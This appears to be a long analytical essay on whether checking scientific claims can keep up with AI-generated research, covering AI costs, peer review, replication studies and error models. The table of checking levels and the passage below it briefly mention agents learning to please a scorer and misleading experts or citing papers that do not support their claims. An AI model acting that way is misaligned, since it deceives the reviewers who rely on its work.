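*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest soon after AI first reaches a level of ability. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

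Checking has also become cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in policy research. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the share found by the best system reached 99%.

The main objection is that falling AI prices make papers cheaper to write as well as to check. Suppose AI can write a paper for $130 and check it for $13. If both prices fall 13-fold, to $10 and $1, checking still costs a tenth as much as writing.

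If AI does all the checking, a constant ratio of checking costs to writing costs may be enough. Someone who spends $13,000 on writing and $1,300 on checking could produce and check 100 papers before the price drop and 1,300 after it. The share of errors that get through stays the same, but their number rises 13-fold.

The number of papers also won't necessarily grow as fast as AI prices fall. Even the increase that Jayaram and colleagues project for 2026 is only 63%. If prices fall 13-fold in the same year, a conference with a fixed budget can buy about eight times as much AI checking per paper.

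Whether the extra checking helps depends on how much human work it creates. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that raises ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one. After ten runs, someone would have to sort through about 100 objections to find perhaps one critical error. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article similarly argued that benchmark prices cover the AI's thinking, but useful work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, so its total cost probably falls much more slowly than benchmark prices do.

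Checking can catch up with discovery only if the human time needed per paper falls faster than the number of papers rises. Suppose reviewers consider five AI objections to each of 100 papers and spend 12 minutes on each objection, or 100 hours in all. If output grows tenfold and they still have 100 hours, they can spend only six minutes on each paper. Just to keep up, they would have to judge each objection in 72 seconds, or the AI would have to raise only one objection for every two papers.

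Checking could speed up with discovery where objections, like results, are easier to verify than to find. Google's tool rejected a claim in a mathematics paper by constructing a counterexample, which a specialist could check without repeating the tool's search. But journals would have to let such checks replace some human reviewing, and the checking tool would have to catch mistakes that the AI writing the papers tends to make. In experimental fields, experiments would also have to get faster.

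## The view that errors seldom stop progress

Some researchers doubt that science needs to catch most of its errors. One version is that progress depends on the best results, so even many bad papers do little harm. A related view is that the harm depends on the field, because some fields have checks that false claims are unlikely to pass.

### Strong links and weak links

In an essay on the blog Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues for worrying less about bad research. He distinguishes weak-link problems, where the overall result depends on the worst part, from strong-link problems, where it depends on the best. A car with excellent spark plugs and a broken transmission does not run, but a venture capital fund can afford to lose money on most of its companies if one grows to be worth a billion dollars. Mastroianni argues that science is a strong-link problem. Scientists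 eventually dropped phlogiston, the ether and the tiny person curled up inside each sperm cell, and kept the theories that explained the world better.

On this view, much of the effort that goes into peer review is wasted. Mastroianni estimates that researchers spend a combined 15,000 years or so on peer review every year, and argues that reviewers also turn away novel and risky projects, which may include the best ones. He concedes that bad ideas use up time and money, and that a better idea can take more than a lifetime to replace a worse one.

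Max Tabarrok's *a model of strong link science and peer review* describes a simple version of the argument, in which a project's impact rises steeply with its quality. If one project in 100 is worth 1,000 units and each of the others is worth 1, the worst half contributes only 50 of the 1,099 units. Tabarrok concludes that even a perfect filter against the worst half would barely change the average impact.

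With these numbers, though, the filter raises the average from 11 to 21. A funder who didn't fund the worst half could support twice as many of the rest and would find breakthroughs almost twice as often. But if reviewers also reject the breakthrough half the time, the average falls back to 11. The case against peer review therefore depends mostly on how often reviewers reject outstanding work.

To support that point, Mastroianni cites several Nobel laureates who doubted that they, or a great predecessor, could have had the same career today. The physicist Peter Higgs, for example, thought no university would now consider him productive enough to hire. Most of these complaints are about jobs and funding rather than how results are checked.

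### A field that survived hundreds of false results

Chemists have documented 118 elements and announced hundreds more that do not exist, according to *How false discoveries in chemistry led to progress in science* (Oxford University Press, 2015). William Crookes named one victorium, but it was a mixture of two known elements. Fred Allison announced two more, virginium and alabamine, in the early 1930s. Other scientists soon showed that he was wrong, though both names stayed in textbooks for years.

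Chemistry advanced anyway, partly because its checks improved. In 1913 Henry Moseley found a law that gave every element a number, equal to the number of protons in its nucleus, as Oxford University Press' *The undiscovered elements* (2015) explains. Chemists could then see which numbers were missing. False announcements continued, but a new element now had to fill one of a few gaps or be heavier than uranium, the heaviest element then known.

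The errors still slowed progress, though they didn't stop it. Luigi Rolla spent 17 years and more than 50,000 chemical separations looking for element 61. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team bombarded uranium with neutrons and mistook the first evidence of nuclear fission for two new elements. But most false elements took a trained chemist months or years of work, which limited how many there could be. The example therefore shows that a field can survive a large share of false results, but it doesn't show that a field can survive an enormous number of them.

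AI research also seems to depend on a few strong results. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much various innovations reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given level. Its extrapolation from experiments on small models accounts for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold, and the other innovations counted together contributed about 2.6-fold.

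The better rule corrected one published in 2020, which was wrong partly because it was based on tests of only small models. If developers followed the old rule, as the estimate assumes, this one error in a widely used result wasted more computing than all the minor innovations together saved.

### Finding the good results

Mastroianni compares studies to novels, saying that people read the best ones and the worst only take up shelf space. But a false study can read as well as a true one, whereas readers can usually recognise a bad novel within a few pages.

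Suppose a researcher can assess 200 papers a year and one paper in 100 is outstanding, so the researcher finds two a year. If output grows tenfold and the share of outstanding papers stays the same, the researcher still finds two. If all the extra papers are worthless, the researcher finds one every five years, unless recommendations or a good search tool help locate the outstanding ones. The strong-link argument therefore holds only if the share of outstanding papers stays steady or researchers can find them without reading the rest.

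There is some evidence that good papers already get lost. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that publish many papers a year, the most cited works tend to stay the same, and it is hard for new papers to get attention unless they build on those works. Chu and Evans acknowledge in the paper's supplementary information that the cause could be a field's age rather than its size, because a field may settle on a few fruitful ideas as it matures.

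AI could make the search harder for readers. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, report that producing a plausible new paper now takes 30 minutes and no human involvement. They say scrutiny generally worked in the past, when cases of fraud were isolated. A wave of low-quality papers, many based on a single US health survey, also threatens to keep reviewers from assessing more meaningful work, according to Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research ‘weakening quality of science’* (2025).

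### Where one false result does damage

Some uses of science are weak-link problems. Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023), which endorses Mastroianni's argument, lists computer security and many production processes as examples. Mastroianni adds food safety and routine medical care, where a patient mainly needs to avoid bogus treatments.

Readers of Experimental History objected that publishing research can be a weak-link problem too. Their main example was Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, which turned many parents against vaccines. A reply in the same discussion argued that understanding the world is a strong-link problem, while making sure that everyone believes the right things is a weak-link problem. The distinction is useful, but journals and the doctors who read them serve both purposes at once.

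The best measurements of the damage come from medicine. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and redid 3,902 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, without them. Leaving out the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and changed whether it was statistically significant in 16%. Meta-analyses of only a few trials were the most vulnerable. Guideline writers had used reviews with distorted conclusions in 157 documents.

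Most of the meta-analyses kept their direction and significance, as Mastroianni might expect, because the sound trials outweighed the retracted ones. But a doctor who follows one whose result changed may give a patient a useless or harmful treatment, and a brilliant trial elsewhere does not make up for that. The study also covers only trials that journals had already retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that authors corrected only 5% of the reviews that relied on retracted work.

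Safety claims can depend on very few papers. In 2000 a review article concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was safe, and regulators around the world relied on it for 25 years. The journal then retracted it for ethical breaches. Kaurov, who had requested the retraction, says in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that internal documents had shown that employees of the manufacturer, Monsanto, wrote much of the article without being named as authors. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse the retraction. The hidden authorship means that regulators mistook a company's case for an independent one, though it does not show that the safety conclusion was false.

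A reader who uses research at work wrote in a comment on Mastroianni's essay that science also answers many small practical questions, for which the average quality of studies matters most. The strong-link argument describes breakthroughs well but fits this everyday use of research poorly.

### From formal proof to a model's own opinion

The other position is that no single answer covers all of science. Cory-Wright argues that no universal framework can verify every scientific claim. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding and colleagues sort the available checks into eight levels by how hard it is for a wrong result to pass them.

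| Check | Research example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal proof | An agent invents conjectures and proves them, and a proof assistant checks each proof | The formal statement may differ from the question someone meant to ask |
| 2. Runnable test | An agent proposes an equation and tests it on data held back for the purpose | Other equations may fit equally well |
| 3. Physical measurement or simulation | A robotic laboratory varies the recipe for a thin film and measures how easily charge moves through it | The result may not hold for recipes outside the tested range |
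| 4. Cited sources | An agent sorts papers by whether they support or contradict a claim | The papers may be wrong, or the conclusion may not follow from them |
| 5. Learned score | A trained model scores each step of an argument | The agent may learn to please the scorer |
| 6. Expert judgment | A scientist approves an agent's hypothesis before laboratory work begins | The scientist may defer to the agent |
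| 7. Agreement among AI agents | Several agents vote on a hypothesis | The agents may share a mistake |
| 8. A model's own opinion | GPT-4 judges results from ChemCrow, a chemistry agent | GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones |

The top and bottom of the ladder are easy to defend, but the order in the middle is debatable. Ding and colleagues rank experts below cited sources because an agent can mislead an expert. But an agent can also cite a real paper that does not support its claim, and an expert may notice the mismatch.

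Some parts of a project can also be checked better than others. Suppose an agent chooses where to point a telescope and then interprets the light it collects. Follow-up observations test the choice of target, but nothing in the system tests the interpretation. Ding and colleagues warn that success on the well-checked part can lend undeserved credibility to the rest.

Even a physical check covers only what the instruments measure. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them. A laboratory test can also show that a reaction occurred without showing that an agent's explanation of the mechanism is right.

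### Use as a check

People also test a claim when they build something that depends on it. The Chinese scientists who discovered the malaria drug artemisinin screened many natural compounds and had no use for those that did not work against malaria, however good the reasons for trying them. A chip based on a false claim about its circuits gives wrong outputs. If a supposedly faster algorithm is slow, the first timing run shows it.

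Using results can also help researchers find the good ones. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) agrees with Chu and Evans that new ideas have trouble spreading in large fields, but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test for itself. Its examples are deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. A biologist can try CRISPR on some cells and see whether it cuts the intended gene, without first reading everything else published that year.

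But using a finding tests it only if failure looks different from success. Many patients get better without treatment and others get worse despite it, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. One of Mastroianni's commenters pointed to medical reversals, in which better studies overturn an established treatment. The faulty rule for training language models was hard to spot for a similar reason. Models trained by it worked, and developers could detect the wasted computing only by comparing those models with ones trained another way.

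A false claim can stand much longer if nobody builds on it. Rolla realised soon after announcing element 61 that the discovery was a mistake, but retracted it only 15 years later, in an obscure journal. *The undiscovered elements* describes science as self-correcting "at least on issues which are really interesting". An error that nobody uses does little harm, but it can do harm once someone, or a research agent searching old papers, relies on it. Citation is less likely than use to expose an error, because authors can cite a result without testing it, as many did with the falsified omega-3 trial.

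### What the two positions predict

If science is a strong-link problem, a field's progress should depend on the quality of its best work and hardly at all on the share of its papers that are false. Ma and others who think checking limits progress would expect a slowdown as unchecked claims pile up. The strong-link view also implies that AI can speed up a field without better checking, as long as it produces some outstanding results and people notice them. Researchers who expect checking to keep pace think this speedup requires better checking. Mastroianni would go further and expect science to benefit if journals relaxed peer review.

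If the type of check matters most, the same AI systems should speed up mathematics and chip design much more than nutrition research. A limit that applied to all of science would hold back mathematics too. Wei also expects checking to be easy in some fields and hard in others. On this view, AI reviewers won't remove that difference, although some people expect them to. An AI system can review a thousand nutrition papers in an hour, but someone still has to run a trial to find out whether a diet prevents heart disease.

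## The arithmetic that separates the three views

A small model of one field shows what each view has to assume. Before AI, researchers put forward 100 claims a month and check them all. The checks never err, and half the claims turn out to be true, so the field gains 50 confirmed claims a month. With AI, researchers put forward 1,000 claims a month. Better tools let the checkers get through 240, but only a tenth of the claims are now true. If the checkers choose at random, they confirm 24 a month on average, less than half as many as before.

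The number of confirmed claims is the number checked times the share of those that are true. Checking capacity rose 2.4-fold but the true share fell fivefold, so fewer claims were confirmed. If half the checked claims had still been true, the checkers would have confirmed 120. That would have been a tax, because progress would have risen only 2.4-fold while output rose tenfold. With 240 checks, the tax becomes a decline when the true share of the checked claims drops below 50/240, or about 21%, because the field then confirms fewer than the 50 claims it confirmed before. If capacity stays at 240 while output keeps growing, the field faces a limit, because it can never confirm more than 240 claims a month.

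Triage can prevent the decline. If it raises the true share of the checked batch to 40%, the checkers confirm 96 claims, nearly twice the old 50. This takes very good triage, because the batch has to include 96 of the 100 true claims and only 144 of the 900 false ones. Matching the old 50 is much easier, because the screen only has to be about 2.4 times as likely to pick any given true claim as any given false one.

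The decline also requires that checkers can't recognise the old kind of work. Suppose the original 100 claims are still among the 1,000, and half of them are still true. Checkers who start with those 100 confirm 50, and their other 140 checks confirm about eight more. As in Achim's model of journals, the damage occurs because quality is hidden.

Whether a backlog builds up also depends on triage. Ma's condition requires the total checking time for all claims to fit within the time available. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, counts only the share of claims sent for a full check. In the small model, that share has to stay below 24%. At 30%, the backlog grows by 60 claims every month.

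### How many positive findings are true

The true share depends partly on what researchers choose to test. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the share of positive findings that are true:

share true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

R is the prior odds, meaning the number of true hypotheses tested for each false one. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, and α is the chance that it reports one that doesn't exist. Typical targets are 0.8 for power and 0.05 for α.

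Suppose researchers test 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones, so R is 0.1. They get 80 true positives and 50 false ones, so 62% of their positive findings are true. If they instead test the same 100 true hypotheses and 10,000 false ones, R is 0.01. They still get 80 true positives but 500 false ones, and the share that are true drops to 14%, even though the studies are just as well done. AI could lower R by making it easier to test unlikely hypotheses. It would raise R if it proposed hypotheses that were true more often than people's.

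Bias lowers the share of positive results that are true. Ioannidis defines bias as the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive, for example because they tried several methods and kept the best. At R = 0.1, a bias of 10% cuts the share of positive results that are true from 62% to 36%. Repeated testing also lowers this share if only the positive results count. If ten teams test the same hypothesis and at least one gets a positive result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is 20%. The same would hold for a research agent that ran ten independent tests and reported only that at least one had worked.

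*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) puts the formula more simply. A positive study multiplies the prior odds by power/α, which is 16 with the usual values. A second, independent positive study multiplies them by 16 again. Starting from R = 0.01, the first study raises the odds to 0.16, a 14% chance that the finding is true, and the second raises them to 2.56, a 72% chance. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) also shows that replication raises the share of findings that are true.

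Ioannidis's title claims more than the formula can establish, because nobody knows R for most fields. Goodman and Greenland (2007) also call the argument partly circular, because the model gives studies so little weight as evidence that none could provide more than modest support. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any significance threshold. With α at 0.001 and power still at 0.8, 89% of positive findings are true even at R = 0.01, though researchers would need larger studies to maintain that power.

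### What a filter lets through

Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and a check wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, so it accepts 760 true claims. If its recall is 21%, a figure measured for AI reading manuscripts, it also accepts 158 false claims. Then 17% of the accepted claims are false, only slightly less than the 20% without any check. At 90% recall, the check accepts only 20 false claims, and the false share is 2.6%.

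But even 90% recall isn't enough when most claims are false. If 900 of the 1,000 are false, as in the small model with AI, the same check accepts 95 true claims and 90 false ones, so nearly half of what it accepts is false. When a larger share of a field's claims are false, the field needs better checks just to keep its literature as reliable as it was.

### Errors in chains of claims

So far we have treated each claim separately, but researchers build on earlier results. If a conclusion needs 50 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, all 50 are right 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 5% error per step, they are all right only 8% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the conclusion.

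Checking along the way helps. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) calculates how often a person must check an agent's work to keep each stretch between checks at least 80% likely to be free of errors. The person has to check every four steps if the error rate is 5% per step, every 22 steps at 1%, and every 223 steps at 0.1%. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) gives another reason to check early, because each further step makes the original basis harder to reconstruct. It proposes that before a project moves to its next stage, someone should examine the claims the stage depends on and either settle any doubts or explicitly accept the risk.

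Independent arguments for a conclusion can offset the errors that accumulate in long chains of reasoning. Suppose researchers find a second 50-step argument that reaches the same conclusion as the first but shares no steps with it. At a 1% error rate per step, each argument fails 39% of the time, but both fail only 16% of the time. With five such arguments, at least one is sound 99% of the time. At a 5% error rate per step, that figure is only 33%.

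Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, argue that mathematicians can trust long proofs because real proofs are networks, with many routes connecting the same claims. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a single chain of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Each route through a network also gets less reliable with length, but the number of routes can grow as fast as that reliability falls. Viteri and DeDeo applied a model of belief to 48 machine-aided proofs, most of them with more than 10,000 steps. At a 1% error rate per step, the model gave an average confidence of at least 93% in the final theorem of every proof.

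That figure measures how confident a reasoner would be, and a reasoner can be confident of something false. In the model, belief in a conclusion also strengthens belief in the steps that lead to it. The result explains how a dense network of claims can be trustworthy, provided that the support for them is independent. Ten papers that rely on the same flawed dataset add no independent support.

In *Is This Correct?* (2022), Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues ask whether a literature can get rid of an error. In their simplest model, a tree of claims grows from one false claim. Every later claim is correctly reasoned from an earlier one, so it inherits the error. Some new authors check back along the chain of claims for a set number of steps. When they find the error, they mark that part of the chain as false, and nobody builds on it again.

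The error always dies out if at least six sevenths of new authors check and each check goes back at least five steps. If a quarter or fewer check, the error can survive forever, however far back the checks go. It can also survive if checks go back only two steps, even when almost everyone checks. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues do not establish what happens between a quarter and six sevenths.

Errors can survive without taking over the literature. If checks are rare but go back far enough, the largest group of claims resting on an undetected error makes up a share of the literature that approaches zero as the literature grows. The surviving errors are then more like an ongoing loss than a decline.

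*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) extends the model to claims that build on several others, and to a few authors who insert errors on purpose. Errors still die out if enough authors check deeply enough. When checks can miss errors, the share of authors who check, multiplied by the recall of each check, has to reach the threshold. If the threshold were six sevenths, recall would have to be about 86% even if everyone checked.

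### When checkers share mistakes

How much repeating a check raises recall depends on whether its misses are independent. Suppose one AI review finds half the errors in a paper. If reviews miss errors independently, five of them together miss only about 3%. But if the model can't detect 40% of the errors and each review finds five sixths of the rest, one review still finds half, while five reviews, or even 500, miss 40%.

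A standard formula estimates that n checkers whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent checkers. A correlation of zero means their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of one means they always err together. The result stays below 1/ρ however large n becomes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of gaps like this between actual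 and independent voting.

Models' mistakes do not necessarily become more independent as the models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies at choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

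In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's test, adding weaker models to a larger group of leading ones roughly doubled the number of effective judges. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone, so independence helps little if the extra checkers are poor. These experiments used short judging tasks, and correlations may differ for research papers.

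A different kind of check probably adds more than another AI reviewer. An experiment, for example, doesn't depend on what a language model tends to overlook. But *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that a design and its tests can share a mistake in the specification. If the same misunderstanding shapes both, the design will pass the tests.

### How much faster research can go

Even perfect checks take time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of them for checking. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6 times. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 4.8 times. The speed-up can't reach five times, because the checking still takes 20 days.

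This is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward for computers in 1967. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Once the other work takes only eight days, speeding up the checks matters more than speeding up anything else. Halving the checking time cuts the project to 18 days, while making the other work instantaneous cuts it only to 20.

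The law assumes that the amount of checking stays the same and that the stages happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that teams can overlap generation and checking, and sometimes reuse old checks. In its made-up example, a design change takes 100 units of time, including 70 for checking. A generator that is 20 times as fast makes the whole change only 1.23 times as fast. If engineers can also show that three quarters of the old checks still apply, the change becomes 3.08 times as fast, even with some extra record-keeping. But a change that affects the whole chip may require them to redo all the checks.

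Liang applies the same reasoning to the people who direct AI agents. These people have to specify what they want wherever the agent can't guess it, and inspect a share of the output. Both kinds of work grow in proportion to the length of the task. In one of Liang's simulations, a much more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a task ten times as long still took ten times the effort.

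Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions. The assumption about inspection fails where a machine can do the checking, as with proofs or well-tested code. The effort of specifying a task would grow more slowly if the agent learned what its user wanted while working on it. Even under the original assumptions, AI lets one person oversee more than twice as much work, a large gain, though human effort eventually limits it.

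### How a claim becomes accepted fact

*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) models a research community. In each round, a researcher either tests a new hypothesis or repeats a test of a published one. Each hypothesis has a tally that goes up by one for each published positive result and down by one for each published negative result. The tallies of true hypotheses tend to rise and those of false ones tend to fall, so replication gradually separates them.

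The number of successes a hypothesis needs before it is more likely true than false depends on conditions in its field. If a tenth of new hypotheses are true, power is 0.8 and the false-positive rate (α) is 0.05, most hypotheses with a tally of two are true. If only one in a thousand is true, power is 0.6, α is 0.1 and many results go unpublished, a hypothesis needs a tally of five or more. The conditions that make first studies unreliable also make replications unreliable. The share of new hypotheses that are true and the false-positive rate matter most.

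Replicating more often has little effect on how far a given tally, such as three published successes, can be trusted. It mainly allows more hypotheses to reach a high tally. Concentrating replications on promising hypotheses helps a field find more truths, because more true hypotheses reach high tallies, but it hardly changes the share of high-tally hypotheses that are true.

Publishing failed replications makes tallies more trustworthy. In a field that tests many unlikely hypotheses, most new positive findings are false, and failed replications remove them from the pool that later replications draw on. McElreath and Smaldino see much less value in publishing negative results about new hypotheses, because most of those hypotheses were already unlikely to be true.

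Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, instead model belief in a single claim. Readers start with some degree of belief in the claim and update it after every published test. They accept the claim as fact once their belief passes a high threshold, such as 99.9%, and discard it if belief falls below a low one. They know how often tests err but don't correct for unpublished negative results.

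Suppose tests come out positive 60% of the time if a claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12, and each negative result divides them by about 2.4. A thousand tests of a false claim produce about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If all of them are published, readers soon reject the claim. If all the positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones are published, readers see about two negative results for each positive one. Together, those three results roughly double the odds, so readers grow more confident in the false claim even though most published results are negative.

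With these error rates and a strict threshold, Nissen and colleagues find that a false claim will probably become accepted unless a negative result is at least 20% as likely as a positive one to be published. They cite an analysis of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative. Demanding more evidence doesn't solve the problem, because the average new paper moves belief in the wrong direction. Publishing more negative results helps, especially for claims that are close to acceptance.

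Researchers who try several analyses until one gives a positive result make false claims harder to stop. If the real false-positive rate is 25% but readers believe it is 5%, a false claim can become accepted even when every negative result is published.

Nissen and colleagues argue that the apparent benefit McElreath and Smaldino find in leaving out negative results comes partly from judging a claim only by its tally, the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. One negative result gives a tally of −1, and so do three positive and four negative results. But if false positives are very rare, three positives are strong evidence that the claim is true. Nissen and colleagues accept that a larger literature takes longer to search, a problem that grows as AI produces more papers. Their model is limited to minor facts that rest on one or two dozen studies, and it assumes that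 people keep testing a claim until they settle it, whereas real researchers often lose interest.

### The quantities in dispute

People who hold different views about errors can accept all of these formulas and still disagree about the values to put into them.

| Quantity | If checking sets the limit | If checking speeds up with discovery | If errors seldom stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Rises as plausible work becomes cheap | Falls, at least where AI can train against good checks | Matters little if the best results stand out |
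| Recall | Stays low for most research | Rises as AI reviewers improve | Has to be high only where one error does great harm |
| Cost per check | Stays high where experts or experiments are needed | Falls at least as fast as output grows | Is low where people can simply try a result |
| Independence of checkers | Is low, because AI reviewers and AI authors share blind spots | Is high enough once proofs and tests supplement AI reviewers | Comes from practical use, which exposes many errors |
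| Reliance on unchecked work | Is high, so errors spread | Falls as more work is checked | Is mostly harmless outside areas such as medicine |

The effort per check is hard to summarise in one number because finding an error and confirming it are different tasks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) separates them, using one AI step to propose errors and another to judge whether each would invalidate the solution. If the second step reliably removes trivial and mistaken objections, experts have less to read, but recall falls if it also removes valid ones.

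Relying on unchecked claims becomes riskier as the share that are true falls. In the small model with AI, random checking leaves 76 true and 684 false claims unchecked each month, so using them all is worthwhile only if the average harm from a false claim is less than a ninth of the average benefit from a true one.

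## What the replication studies show about false findings

Researchers in the behavioural sciences seldom repeat each other's studies, as *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* points out, although people often assume that such repeats will expose false results. Several large projects have therefore repeated batches of published studies. People did both the original research and the checking, so the results show how well a field weeds out false findings at human speed.

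### What the projects found

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three major psychology journals. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, showed their plans to the original authors, and chose samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if it passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect in the replications was half as large as in the original studies.

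Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 62% gave a significant result in the original direction. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) adds that the effects that replicated were about 75% as large as the originals, while the others were close to zero. An earlier project found a similar replication rate, 61%, for 18 economics experiments.

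The latest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, mentioned earlier, 151 of 274 claims (55%) held up. The claims came from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The rate is 49% if each paper counts equally, regardless of how many of its claims the teams tested. On that measure, 40% of papers showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect that did not match the original pattern. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure covers only 13 papers, and chance could explain the differences between disciplines.

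Biologists have had at least as much trouble replicating findings. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues) describes a project that ran from 2013 to 2020 and set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. It completed only 50. These often gave evidence that was weaker than the original results or conflicted with them.

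A Brazilian project took a random sample of the country's life science papers and chose experiments from them that used three common laboratory methods. It assigned each of 60 experiments to three laboratories and did not tell them the original results. According to eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the organisers, the laboratories produced data for 143 replications. A committee that had not seen the results excluded almost a third of these, mostly for problems such as departures from the plan or poor documentation. The remaining 97 covered 47 experiments, and between 15% and 45% of the findings held up, depending on the criterion.

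### Why a failed replication does not prove a claim false

Researchers have no agreed test of whether a finding has replicated. In the Open Science Collaboration's psychology project, 36% of findings replicated if the replication had to be statistically significant, 39% if the replicating team judged the outcome, and 47% if the original effect had to fall within the replication's margin of error. With the original and new data pooled, 68% of the effects were significant.

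SCORE applied 13 criteria for a successful replication and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Pooling the original and replication data gave the highest rate, because it counts the original evidence again, and SCORE had selected only claims with positive results. Criteria that require the two effects to be about the same size gave some of the lowest rates. They count a replication as a failure if its effect is much smaller or much larger than the original.

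Journals' preference for significant results makes this mismatch in effect size likely. In SCORE, the original studies had a median correlation of 0.25 and a median sample size of 206, while the replications had a median correlation of 0.10 and a median sample size of 545. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study with a sample of 206 would reach significance in the right direction only if it found a correlation of about 0.14 or more, so every such result would exaggerate the effect. A replication with a sample of 545 would still miss the effect about a third of the time, even though the original study was right that it exists.

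A replication can also fail because it differs from the original in a way that matters. SCORE gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or switch to the current president, and someone in another country could use that country's leader. Which choice gives a fair test depends on why the original effect occurred, which researchers may not know.

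This uncertainty lets people explain away results they dislike. In one cancer replication, the team could not get all the original cell lines and planned to use others from the same disease. The reviewers who approved the plan raised no concerns about this. When the experiment failed to find the effect, reviewers suggested the different cells were the reason and wanted the team to call the result inconclusive. That explanation might be right, but someone would have to test it.

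A successful replication doesn't prove that a finding is true either. If both studies use the same faulty questionnaire, the result may replicate perfectly and still be misinterpreted.

For these reasons, SCORE's 49% is not an estimate of the share of published claims that are true. The sample was also limited: of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164, and they tended to choose studies that were feasible to repeat. But bad luck and poor replications alone can't easily explain the low replication rates in several projects and the much smaller effects the replications found. At the least, published papers in these fields have often overstated effects.

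### What it costs to check

The cancer project spent about $53,000 per completed experiment, and a replication took 197 weeks on average from choosing the paper to publishing the result. Laboratory work took 90 of those weeks, and preparing for it took another 12. The remaining time went to designing the experiment, analysing the data, writing up the results and two rounds of peer review.

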